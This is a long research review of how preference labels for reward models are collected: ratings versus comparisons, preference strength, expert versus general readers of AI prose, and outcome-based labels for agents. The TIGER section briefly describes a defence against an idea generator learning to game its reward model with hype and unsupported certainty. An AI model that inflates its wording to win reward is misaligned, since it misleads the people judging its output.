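The experts used the same rating scale very differently. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of extreme scores (1s and 5s) ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. Comparisons avoid this problem, because a harsh rater and a generous one can still agree on which of two paintings is better.

But comparisons only produce an order. They cannot show whether the best of 50 landscapes is a masterpiece or just better than the other 49. They also cannot rank a landscape against a figure painting, because nobody compared paintings from different categories. Zhao and colleagues solved these problems by combining the formats. They chose a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on closely, used them as fixed points on the five-point scale, and then used the comparisons to place the other paintings around them.

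The researchers calculated the combined scores with two different formulas as a check. The results differed by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.282 points without the fixed points. The scores therefore do not depend much on the choice of formula, but they could still be wrong, because both calculations used the same judgements and fixed points.

### Whether comparisons repaid their cost

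The experts spent about 7 hours in total on ratings and 108 hours on comparisons, an average of 28 minutes per expert for rating and more than seven hours for comparing. Experts' median times for a single comparison were only 21 to 28 seconds, but the design called for 612 comparisons, whereas 50 paintings require only 50 ratings for each property.

Zhao and colleagues argue that comparisons get more out of each expert. A ranking based on one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.860 on average with the ranking from all five, and they call this comparable to the 0.910 that three experts' ratings achieved against the full set of ratings. But three experts could rate all the paintings in a category in about an hour and a half, a fifth of the time one expert needed for the comparisons.

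A rough calculation points the same way. If the average correlation between two experts is *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of *k* experts' combined judgement:

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The average correlation between two experts' rankings was 0.739 for comparisons and 0.621 for ratings. Five experts' comparisons would therefore have a reliability of about 0.93, and nine experts' ratings about 0.94. The nine sets of ratings would take a little over four hours in total, and the five sets of comparisons 36 hours. These reliabilities are only estimates, because the formula assumes that experts make independent errors. But they suggest that a collector who wanted a reliable order, and could find four more specialists, would have done better to collect ratings from nine experts than comparisons from five.

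Comparisons are easier to justify when specialists are scarce or when small differences near the top matter. When the researchers removed one expert from the panel, on average 86% of the top ten paintings stayed the same with comparisons and 71% with ratings. Fewer comparisons would probably have been enough. When Zhao and colleagues used a vision-language model's judgements in place of people's, 612 pairs gave almost the same ranking as all 1,225, and accuracy levelled off well before 612. They did not test how few pairs human experts would need, or compare the formats with equal hours of work.

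### How strongly someone prefers the winner

A bare choice records which option someone prefers but not by how much. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, give the example of a person who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, which doesn't show which preference is stronger. Strength matters when a system has to weigh risks. A small chance of disaster might be justified to get a good result instead of a mediocre one, but only if the preference for the good result is strong. Knowing the strength also helps a reward model predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If someone strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, they probably prefer B to C.

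The Bradley–Terry model can estimate how strongly people prefer A to B from how often they choose A, but large projects often collect only one judgement per pair. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore looked for other signs of strength, such as how quickly an annotator chooses. Their training method, ResponseRank, sorts comparisons by one of these signs and trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the stronger preferences. It uses only the order of the comparisons, and it can sort each annotator's separately, so that a naturally fast annotator does not appear to have stronger preferences than a slow one.

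For two comparisons, let *s*₁ be the model's score difference for the stronger preference and *s*₂ the difference for the weaker one, each measured as the winner's score minus the loser's. The method then maximises

exp(*s*₁) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + 1) × exp(*s*₂) / (exp(*s*₂) + 1)

The value is highest when both differences are positive and *s*₁ is the larger. If *s*₁ is 2.20 and *s*₂ is 0.41, the value is about 0.47. If the model swaps the two differences, it falls to about 0.12. The ordinary Bradley–Terry calculation would score both cases equally, because the model predicts the right winners with the same pair of differences. With only one comparison, ResponseRank gives exactly the same result as Bradley–Terry.

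Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signs of strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four crowdworkers had judged each pair of chatbot answers:

- **Agreement among annotators** worked best. It raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training. With about 30% fewer pairs, it still matched the ordinary method's final result.
- **Stated strength**, where annotators marked a preference as slight or clear, added only 0.6 points, which could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.414).
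- **Response time** performed poorly. In principle, people decide faster when they have a strong preference, and the method did well with simulated response times. But the MultiPref annotators also had to record strengths, categories and reasons, which probably obscured how long the choice itself took.

The weak result for stated strength seems to conflict with HelpSteer2-Preference, where weighting by strength raised accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7%. The difference may be because the NVIDIA team averaged the answers of three annotators. A response counted as "much better" only if nearly all of them strongly preferred it, so the measure combined stated strength with agreement. NVIDIA's annotators also had three levels of strength, each with a written definition, whereas MultiPref's annotators had two levels.

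Measuring agreement is expensive because it requires several judgements of every pair. The 30% saving applies to pairs that already had four judgements each. With the same budget, a collector could have bought single judgements of up to four times as many pairs, a trade-off Kaufmann and colleagues did not test. Agreement also differs slightly from strength of preference, since four people can all prefer the same answer by only a small margin.

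### Which pairs to show

No answer format helps if annotators cannot see a difference between the options, which can easily happen when a computer chooses the pairs. To save human effort, many systems use active learning, which means asking the questions whose answers should improve the model most. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, used it for robot tasks such as closing a door or a window. They trained several copies of a reward model and picked the pairs of movements on which the copies' predictions differed most.

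With artificial labels, choosing pairs this way improved learning on some tasks and made no difference on others. But Hejna and Sadigh write that the selected pairs "often look identical to humans", because they might differ only by small changes in the angles of the robot's joints. People then have to guess which is better, whereas a program can always compute the answer from the true reward.

To address this, the researchers let people skip difficult pairs and chose more of the pairs at random. They also let the robot practise longer between rounds of questions, so that it would have more data to offset people's mistakes. After these changes, users rarely needed to skip, and the robots learned several tasks from human answers. However, only four people took part, all of them familiar with robot learning. The researchers also made the changes together, so the results do not show how much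 the skip button helped. In one task, learning suffered only when fewer than about 75% of a user's answers matched the true reward.

A skip option goes against NVIDIA's decision to force a choice. Forcing a choice may reveal small preferences, but 22% of the pairs that passed NVIDIA's first filter averaged out to no preference, and the researchers discarded them. Letting people avoid a choice has a drawback too. In the painting study, some experts never declared a tie, while others did so in up to a quarter of their judgements. Experts who declared more ties tended to agree less with the rest of the panel, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that frequent ties hid real differences in quality.

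Another approach is to choose pairs that differ in a way people can see, and tell them what to look for. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, developed a method for cases where a person has already shown a robot how to do a task but neglected part of it. For example, someone might teach a robot to carry coffee safely past a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The method has four steps:

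1. An existing technique sorts the features of the task into those the person taught well, those they taught poorly and those that are irrelevant.
2. The system keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the poorly taught ones and assumes that the irrelevant ones hardly matter.
3. It selects the pair of movements whose comparison should reduce its remaining uncertainty most. Nearly all of that uncertainty now concerns the poorly taught features, so the two movements usually differ in those.
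4. It names these features and asks the person to focus on them when choosing.

In simulations without the explanations, the learned reward led to movements that were on average 13.0% better than those from standard active learning after five questions, and 11.3% better after ten. Merker and colleagues then tested the method with 12 people, who answered ten questions for each task. Better pairs and explanations each improved the results significantly, and using both improved them by more than the two separate effects added together. Participants found questions with explanations easier to answer but did not significantly prefer them overall.

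The user study gave the method favourable conditions. The researchers supplied the correct list of poorly taught features instead of having the system detect them, and they told participants what the robot should aim for, so the study measured how well people could convey a goal they had been given. In simulations with a single poorly taught feature, explanations focused on that feature helped at first, but performance declined as the questions continued because the answers did not show how to balance it against the others. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the feature for the same reason. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the system learns, but have not tested this with people. The method also needs a starting list of candidate features, which is much easier to write for carrying a cup of coffee than for good prose.

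## Literary quality: trained writers and general readers

Anyone collecting overall judgements of prose has to decide which readers to ask. People trained in creative writing and general readers can give opposite answers about the same texts, so a reward model trained on one group's labels may predict the other group's preferences poorly.

### The same excerpts judged by both groups

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had trained writers and general readers judge the same pairs of excerpts. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all of them students or graduates of leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. These writers imitated 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Colson Whitehead, in excerpts of up to 450 words. They had no time limit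 and earned $75 per excerpt. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt, with 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a summary of the passage to write. Newer models have replaced all three, so the study is now more useful as evidence about readers than about how well AI can write.

The researchers put together 150 pairs, each with one human and one AI excerpt. Three of the trained writers judged each pair, but none judged a pair that included their own work. Nineteen general readers also judged each pair, drawn from a pool of 516 college graduates from the United States or Britain who worked through Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Readers chose the excerpt that was "better in terms of writing quality" and gave their reasons, without knowing who or what had written either one.

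Trained readers strongly favoured the human writing, with an odds ratio of 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.28). General readers favoured the AI, with an odds ratio of 1.82 (1.53 to 2.15). The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. Here the researchers divided the odds that readers chose an AI excerpt by the odds that they chose a human one. A ratio of 0.13 means that trained readers chose the AI excerpt about 26.7% of the time:

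- odds of choosing the AI excerpt: 0.267 / 0.733 = 0.364
- odds of choosing the human excerpt: 0.733 / 0.267 = 2.745
- odds ratio: 0.364 / 2.745 = 0.13

Every win for one excerpt is a loss for the other, so this ratio is the square of the ordinary odds and makes preferences look stronger than they are. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the result as an eightfold preference, but trained readers chose the human excerpt a little under three times as often as the AI one. The general readers' ratio of 1.82 means they chose the AI excerpt about 57% of the time. Similarly, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI text in a New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, although these readers had chosen to take the quiz.

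### What a pooled label would hide

Trained readers agreed moderately well about quality, with a kappa of 0.41. General readers hardly agreed at all, with a kappa of 0.08. If their choices were evenly balanced overall, two general readers would pick the same excerpt about 54% of the time. They would agree at that rate if general readers split 64 to 36 on every pair of excerpts, since 0.64² + 0.36² = 0.54.

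Even so, general readers' labels contain information. If kappa is treated as the average correlation between two readers, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.62 for 19 general readers and 0.68 for three trained ones. The verdict of a large panel of general readers would therefore be nearly as repeatable as that of a small panel of trained readers, but the two verdicts would often differ.

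A collector who needs a single label for each pair might take the majority of all 22 votes. The table shows how often readers chose the AI excerpt and the result of combining the two groups' votes.

| Model | Trained readers | General readers | All 22 readers counted equally | Groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.3% | 62.1% | 56.3% | 40.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.3% | 59.7% | 57.5% | 51.5% |
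| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.3% | 50.3% | 46.1% | 34.8% |
| Average | 27.3% | 57.4% | 53.3% | 42.3% |

If every reader counts equally, the AI excerpt wins with an average of 11.7 of the 22 votes. Split by model, the excerpts from GPT-4o and Claude would also win on average, but Gemini's would lose. These are averages, so the majority on a particular pair could go either way. Trained readers supplied only 14% of the votes, and would have needed to supply about a quarter for the human writing to win on average. The winning label therefore depends on how many trained and general readers the collector hires.

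Pooling the votes also produces a preference that neither group holds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the AI excerpts would score about 0.13 higher than the human ones on the pooled votes. They would score 0.30 higher on general readers' votes alone and 0.98 lower on trained readers' votes alone.

### After training on the authors' books

Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, training it further on the author's complete works except the passage to be imitated. Trained readers now preferred the AI excerpts too, choosing them for quality 57.8% of the time (odds ratio 1.87), while the figure for general readers rose to 69.9% (odds ratio 5.42). Asked which excerpt was closer to the author's style, trained readers chose the AI 74.1% of the time and general readers 80.3%. Trained readers' agreement about quality rose to a kappa of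 0.67. Among general readers, kappa never exceeded 0.26 on either question.

Fine-tuning seems to have removed habits that trained readers disliked. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. This is weak evidence about the cause, because the detector flagged almost all the prompted AI text and none of the human text, so readers who disliked prompted AI text for any reason would nearly always have disliked flagged text too. Clichés are better evidence, since they accounted for about 16% of the link between detection and trained readers' choices before fine-tuning and a negligible share afterwards, but most of the link remains unexplained. There were also only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, and the researchers had GPT-4o correct the grammar and inconsistencies in them before anyone judged them.

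The difference between the two groups after fine-tuning also calls for some caution. The first version of the paper, from October 2025, reported no significant difference with 131 general readers. The researchers had planned for 120, but later expanded the group to 516 and found a clear difference. In both versions, general readers preferred the AI's writing before and after fine-tuning, so that result is more secure than the size of the difference between the groups.

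### What ordinary preference data teach about style

Reward models learn mostly from judgements of chatbot answers, in which style is one consideration among many. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), researchers at ByteDance and their collaborators tested how well such models recognise the better written of two texts when neither contains obvious errors. Their test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese, including fiction, poetry, scripts and advertising copy.

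Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of them for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the prompt. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training scored the rest from 0 to 3. A score of 2 meant competent but predictable, and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point and the texts were similar enough in length.

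Four standard reward models, which output only a score, picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. Reward models reach about 95% on the parts of RewardBench that test for factual errors, unsafe content and failure to follow instructions. One reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing scored 81.8% on the English pairs and 73.3% on the Chinese ones. But two others of this type scored between 50.3% and 62.6%, and the three averaged about 65% across both languages. General-purpose language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%, and those designed to reason at length did no better. Writing out the reasoning first may help, but the best model's score probably also depended on something else, such as its training data or the language model it was built on.

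The researchers conclude that ordinary preference training mainly teaches models to detect errors. This is plausible, because a reward model can predict many labels just from whether one answer is wrong or ignores part of the request. Few of the NVIDIA annotators' explanations mentioned style, for example, and if few labels depend on style, a reward model would gain little accuracy by learning about it.

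The 52.7% figure probably overstates the failure slightly. One of the four standard models, AceMath, was built for mathematics. Its English scores are identical to those of another model in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error. The best of the four chose correctly on 62.6% of the English pairs, well above chance for a test of that size. Some answers may also have been guessable from length, since the preferred English texts varied three times as much in length as the rejected ones.

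Differences in taste are another possible explanation. The annotators' rubric reserved the top score for originality, so a reward model that had learned general readers' preferences perfectly might still do badly. A study of editing has labels from both kinds of judge, which are needed to test this explanation.

### Collecting edits instead of choices

When writers edit a text, their changes show where they saw problems, which a choice between two texts does not. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,282 paragraphs drafted by language models and edited by trained writers, who made about eight changes to each. The researchers treated the edited version as the preferred one. Both versions follow the same instruction. The data also include quality scores from 1 to 10 for each paragraph before and after editing.

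The researchers trained a fairly small reward model on 1,000 of the pairs and tested it on five datasets of writing comparisons, four with expert labels and one with votes from the public. Its average accuracy was 74.3% when it learned from both comparisons and scores, 73.4% from scores alone and 67.7% from comparisons alone. Skywork, a general reward model that gets 93% on RewardBench, averaged 60.5%. Part of the new model's success came from distinguishing human from AI writing. On one dataset, where every pair contained one human text and one AI text, it scored 99.8% and an AI detector scored 100%. Without that dataset, the new model's average falls to about 68%.

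Nine experienced writers then tested whether the reward model could pick out better prose:

1. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote 100 drafts of literary fiction, non-fiction and product marketing.
2. Versions of these models trained on the writers' edits produced 20 revisions of each draft.
3. The reward model scored the revisions, and the researchers discarded any that scored lower than the draft.
4. Three writers ranked the original draft, a randomly chosen revision and the highest-scoring revision, without a reward score to guide them.

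In 66% of comparisons, the writers preferred the text that the reward model scored higher. This rose to 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point. An individual writer agreed with the model only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. The size of the score difference was therefore a useful guide to how much confidence to place in the model's preference.

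These results show that a reward model can learn trained writers' taste from a modest number of edits. The researchers did not train a model on choices that took experts the same number of hours, so the results do not show whether edits are a better use of experts' time than choices. Treating the edited version as the winner also assumes that every set of edits improved the text.

The edit-trained model scored only 51.0% on votes from LM Arena, a website where members of the public compare chatbots' answers. What it had learned from writers barely helped it predict these votes. But Skywork scored only 55.8%, so it had not learned much about the public's taste in writing either. This makes it less convincing that a difference in taste fully explains the failures on WritingPreferenceBench. Disagreement among voters may also have kept the scores low. If they agreed as little as the general readers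 in the excerpt study, even a model that always predicted the majority's choice could match at most about 64% of individual votes. The best system in the test reached 59.6%.

### Whether trained taste is more accurate

Trained readers' higher agreement suggests that they notice things other readers miss, and their explanations support this. For one pair, two of the three trained readers separately criticised the same awkward metaphor about uncooked spaghetti. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analysed the reasons readers gave in the first version of the excerpt study. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and emotional impact, while trained readers wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives and how imagery or sentence structure served the meaning. Trained readers' preference for the fine-tuned excerpts also shows that they were not just favouring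 a style that only fellow writers could produce.

Readers may notice some faults only after reading widely. People recognise a cliché only if they have seen it before, so someone who enjoys one AI excerpt might tire of the same phrases after reading 50. If so, trained readers' labels would predict what general readers come to think with more experience. The excerpt study did not test this, but researchers could by having general readers judge the same pairs before and after a month of reading AI prose.

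Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue instead that readers apply different standards and that no single standard is correct. They combined five datasets containing 1,471 stories and judgements from 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length and changes in emotional tone, and trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences. Readers fell into two groups according to the features their models relied on. Readability and rich vocabulary mattered most in one group, mostly non-experts, while the development of themes, variety of expression and emotional movement mattered more in the other, mostly experts. However, each dataset drew on readers with one kind of background, so experts and non-experts judged different stories and answered different questions, which could explain some of the difference between the groups.

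Trained readers might also agree because they learned the same conventions. All 28 in the excerpt study lived in the United States and were aged 25 to 35. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who says the main slogan of American writing programmes changed from "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. Trained readers from an earlier generation might have agreed just as closely but chosen different winners.

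The wording of the question may also have widened the gap. The researchers asked readers to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, so general readers who rewarded flow and clarity were following the instructions. Trained readers added standards of their own, such as originality of voice.

Trained readers may care about things that are not in the text. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that they had preferred AI excerpts. Many said they had lost confidence in their taste, and some now valued writing for the process and intention behind it, which blind comparisons cannot capture.

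Trained readers are probably more accurate than general readers about things that can be checked, such as whether a phrase is overused. But how much a cliché should count against a clear and moving story is a matter of preference, and these studies give no reason to think that trained readers' preferences are the correct ones. Trained readers also disagree among themselves, as experts in other fields do.

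The choice of annotators should therefore depend on who will read the writing. Trained readers can reasonably stand in for editors, readers of literary magazines and writers who hope to publish work they produce with a model. The general readers are closer to the book-buying public and to people who ask a chatbot for a story to enjoy. They do not represent users without degrees or those who speak English as a second language, and nobody in either group judged a text they had requested for their own use. Readers who upvote stories online, another source of labels, are a third audience. Collectors who record which group each label came from can train a model for one audience or choose how to balance several, which they cannot do if they keep only the majority's answer.

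## Professional judgement: business proposals, research ideas and long projects

A reader can judge a story from the page, but the merit of a business plan or a research idea may not become clear for years. People collecting preferences to train a model in good professional judgement can ask several experts, learn the preferences of one trusted expert, or wait to see how decisions turn out. Researchers tried these options in three studies from 2026.

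### Experts' scores and their stated criteria

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model reproduce individual experts' scores for business proposals. AI systems had written the proposals for a 2025 competition, basing them on patents. Nine experts (three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry) had scored the proposals on properties such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size.

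Hirota, Ohkuma and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of PBIG Shared Task at AgentScen 2025*, report that the competition's organisers began with comparisons but switched to scores because annotators agreed too little. They defined each score in writing, so that an idea earned the top score for specificity, for example, if the annotator could picture one clearly defined product, such as a voice-operated washing machine. Agreement on specificity was still low, with Krippendorff's alpha between −0.16 and 0.19 in the three technical fields. Alpha for the other properties ranged from −0.80 to 1.00, probably because few proposals had two scores for the same property.

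After the scoring, Lin and colleagues asked each expert to describe their professional background, explain how they assigned scores, and score a few examples with reasons. They used model editing to add this information to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Model editing changes part of a model's weights to insert new knowledge while disturbing the rest as little as possible. One version used only the expert's background, another added the stated criteria, and a third also included the reasons. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

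The edited models matched 29.4% of scores on average when given background alone. Adding an expert's criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. The average loss was 3.2 percentage points, rising to 5.1 when the researchers also added the reasons. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they cannot put into words. This would be an example of the articulability gap, the part of people's shared preferences that a model can learn from examples but not from written criteria.

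Accuracy also varied by property, from 36% for technical validity to 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues think models do better when the proposal itself contains the evidence. That explanation does not fit market size, which came second at 34% even though it depends heavily on outside knowledge.

### Other explanations for the lower accuracy

Some of the loss may be due to chance. The reported percentages imply at least 43 to 148 scores per expert, depending on the expert. With those minimum totals, adding criteria meant the model got one fewer score right for two of the seven experts and eight fewer for the worst affected. If criteria made no difference and each of the eight changes was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, at least seven would go in the same direction about 7% of the time. Editing with one example raised accuracy by 2.5 to 8.0 points depending on the example, and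 that 5.5-point difference is larger than the average loss from adding criteria.

The experts also wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have given reasons that occurred to them only later. Their standards may also have shifted. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, they repeated only 37.5% of their scores and moved the rest by one point. All the reported shares are multiples of one-eighth, so this result could rest on as few as eight scores. If this rate is typical and the variation is random, no model could predict the experts' exact scores more than about 61% of the time on average. The best a model can do is predict each expert's most likely score. An expert who gives that score with probability *m* will give it both times with probability *m*², so *m* can average at most √0.375, or about 61%.

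The model itself was weak at the task. Before editing, it matched 16.1% of scores, while random guessing on a five-point scale would match 20%. It was off by two or more points over half the time. A model this weak may be unable to apply a detailed standard for innovativeness even when the expert has described it well.

Model editing may also be a poor way to convey criteria. Researchers have used it mostly to change facts, and Lin and colleagues did not test the more common approach, putting the criteria in the prompt. The model's prompt already described each property, so the experts' criteria could add only their own interpretations.

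Written criteria did help in a similar task. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals using a written rubric, then tested whether leading models could predict which of two proposals a researcher preferred. Most models became more accurate when the rubric was added to the prompt, and Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 46% to 60%. The margin of error was around ten points for each model, and a shared rubric differs from one person's account of their own habits. Still, tacit knowledge seems unlikely to be the whole explanation for the business-proposal result. Collectors who want experts' criteria should ask for them before scoring starts and use the scores to check what the experts wrote.

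### Learning one researcher's taste

When experts disagree, a collector can train a separate reward model for each of them. For *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 requests submitted to a service for generating research ideas and had five language models write 2,000 ideas, five for each request. Two doctoral researchers rated every idea from −2 to 2 by how much they liked it, without knowing which model had written it. Even at one minute per idea, this would have taken each of them about 33 hours.

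Gu and colleagues then trained a copy of Qwen3.8-27B on each person's ratings. Most of the training taught it how the person ranked the five ideas for a request. A formula converts the ratings into target shares, where *y* is an idea's rating:

share of an idea = exp(*y*/0.5) / (sum of exp(*y*/0.5) for all five ideas)

Ratings of 2, 1, 0, 0 and −1 become shares of 85.1%, 11.5%, 1.6%, 1.6% and 0.2%. The same formula converts the reward model's scores into shares, and the penalty grows as the model's shares move away from those based on the ratings. With only two ideas, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the score difference doubled. A second, smaller penalty applies when the model's score differs from the person's rating, so the model learns the person's scale as well as the order of the ideas.

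A reward model could predict someone's ratings just by recognising ideas that almost anyone would like. To check for this, Gu and colleagues also tested each reward model on the other person's preferences. They also trained three reward models on scores that language models had given to the same ideas. The table shows how often each reward model correctly ordered two ideas that the researcher had rated differently, on 80 requests left out of training.

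| Source of training labels | Researcher 1's preferences | Researcher 2's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Each researcher's own model predicted their preferences best, but the other researcher's model came close. Guessing would score 50%. On Researcher 1's preferences, the model trained on Researcher 2's ratings achieved 93% of the improvement over guessing that Researcher 1's own model did. In the other direction, the figure was 82%. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to both researchers. It might be general quality, conventions that the two shared, or a preference for ideas from the stronger language models.

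The individual part may be even smaller than it appears in the table. Gu and colleagues used the same 80 requests to choose which saved version of each reward model to keep, which gave each person's own model an advantage. This could easily account for Researcher 1's lead of 1.9 points.

The reward models trained on language models' scores were much worse at predicting either person's judgements. These reward models also received a literature review that the others did not, so the comparison is not exact. Still, the result suggests that a general AI judge would have been a poor substitute for these researchers.

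### Keeping persuasive wording out of the reward

Gu and colleagues next used each doctoral researcher's reward model to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to generate ideas that the researcher would like. Reinforcement learning could have taught it to make ordinary ideas sound exciting. To prevent this, another language model rewrote each idea in plain language before the reward model scored it, removing hype and unsupported certainty while keeping the scientific content. The doctoral researchers had apparently rated the original wording, so their reward models might have learned to favour confident language, but using such language could do little to raise the idea generator's scores.

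An AI judge also scored each original idea from 0 to 4 on faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. The full reward was:

reward = taste score − quality penalties − format penalty − length penalty

Each quality penalty is (4 − score)/4. The length penalty starts at 2,000 characters and rises steadily to 2 points at 4,000. Suppose a 3,000-character idea has a taste score of 1.2 and quality scores of 3, 2, 4, 3 and 4. It loses 1 point for quality and 1 point for length, so its final reward is −0.8.

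These penalties can outweigh the human ratings, because the doctoral researchers' ratings span four points and the AI judge can subtract up to five. An idea generator trained this way learns partly from a language model's scoring of research quality.

Gu and colleagues tested the safeguards using GPT-5.6 Terra as both the source of the ratings and the final judge. Terra chose ideas from the full method over those from a version without the AI quality judge in 69 of 76 comparisons. Removing the rewriting made much less difference, with Terra choosing the full method in 45 of 76. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven, so this is weak evidence that rewriting improves the ideas. Plain rewriting is still a sensible precaution, but they say that someone should check whether it changes an idea's content.

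The two doctoral researchers each compared 30 pairs of ideas, with one idea in each pair from their own generator and the other from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. One preferred their own generator's idea in 19 pairs and the other in 17. The combined result, 36 of 60, could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.16). Neither researcher judged ideas from the other's generator. Only the language models made that comparison, and each preferred the generator trained on its own scores. TIGER therefore gives reasonable evidence that a reward model can learn from one expert's ratings, but not yet that the generator can produce ideas suited to that expert rather than to another.

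### Labels from later outcomes

In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) created labels without annotators. They studied AI agents, language models that carry out long, multi-step tasks such as fixing software or running machine-learning experiments. They define an agent's "taste" as its ability to make good long-term decisions. To measure it, they looked for decision forks, where an agent could go in either of two directions and the later record shows which turned out better.

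They searched 2,677 attempts at software tasks and 1,132 attempts at AI research tasks. A language model read the records and found forks in two ways:

- **Parallel attempts:** It compared a more successful attempt with a less successful one at the same task and found where they diverged. The more successful attempt's direction became the correct answer.
- **Detours:** It looked for a single attempt in which the agent chose a direction, ran into an observable failure and then completed the task another way. The direction that worked became the correct answer.

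In one task, agents had to repair a language model with a damaged component. One agent retrained only that component, while another tried multiplying all its values by different amounts. Pan and colleagues then showed other models the task, the history up to the point where the agents' approaches split, and neutral descriptions of both options, and asked which was better. Retraining was the correct answer because it had left the repaired model with an error score of 7.38, compared with 10.15 for the other method.

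The researchers told the language model that proposed the forks to quote its evidence exactly and to reject cases where the result came mainly from a typo, a crash or luck. A panel of four other models then read only the two options, and the researchers removed any question that all four answered correctly. The panel then read the full record, and the researchers kept only the questions for which all four models chose the labelled answer. Of 4,657 candidate forks, 502 remained. The best model tested got 59.7% right. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the better option in both orders of presentation, so guessing would score 25%.

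### When hindsight misleads

A good decision can fail through bad luck. Pan and colleagues say that an agent with good taste chooses the direction with the better expected outcome, but their labels for parallel attempts use only one result from each direction. Suppose the better direction succeeds 60% of the time and the worse one 40%. When one attempt succeeds and the other fails, the chance that the successful attempt took the better direction is:

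(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 69%

Nearly a third of the labels would be wrong. If the success rates were 90% and 30%, about 95% of labels would be right. Outcome labels are therefore most reliable when the choice makes a large difference. For closer decisions, collectors would need to run each direction many times.

Pan and colleagues give an example of a misleading label that their checks removed. An agent had to fool an image classifier by changing as few pixels as possible. On sample images, a combination of methods succeeded 80% of the time and changed three pixels on average, while a simpler method that changed one pixel succeeded 43% of the time. The combination later ran out of time on the full set of images, so the simpler method was labelled the correct answer, even though the task had not mentioned a time limit. The panel did not unanimously accept this answer, so the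 researchers discarded the question.

The panel could still miss other lucky results, because its prompt included the grader's score for each option and asked which had produced the better outcome. A model could confirm a label by reading the scores, without judging whether the choice was sensible.

The human review has a similar weakness, because the two reviewers judged the labels just after reading how each option turned out. They examined 100 questions, including 30 that the filters had removed. They saw a clear difference between the options in 172 of their 200 judgements, and supported the label in 170 of those. In the other 28, they thought neither decision was meaningfully better or that the choice did not explain the result. The reviewers had also said which option they would choose before they saw the outcomes. Those answers would show whether an experienced person could have foreseen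 the result, but Pan and colleagues did not use them to check the labels.

The models did much worse when they needed foresight. Their average accuracy was 62.3% when the history already contained a decisive fact and 21.0% when the answer became clear only after further work. More reasoning did not help the two models tested with it. Pan and colleagues take this as evidence that models struggle with long-term decisions. But the same pattern would appear if some results were unpredictable, in which case the labels would reward lucky guesses.

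Training on the labels improved performance on new tasks. Pan and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3.6-27B to imitate the reasoning the same model produced when given the answers. On software tasks left out of training, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. Advice from the trained models also raised another agent's success rate on 41 software tasks from 14.6% to 33.7%. But that advice described decisions from earlier attempts at the same tasks and told the agent to run tests before submitting. The researchers did not compare it with advice from the untrained model, so better judgement may explain only part of the improvement.

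### Choosing between several experts, one expert and outcomes

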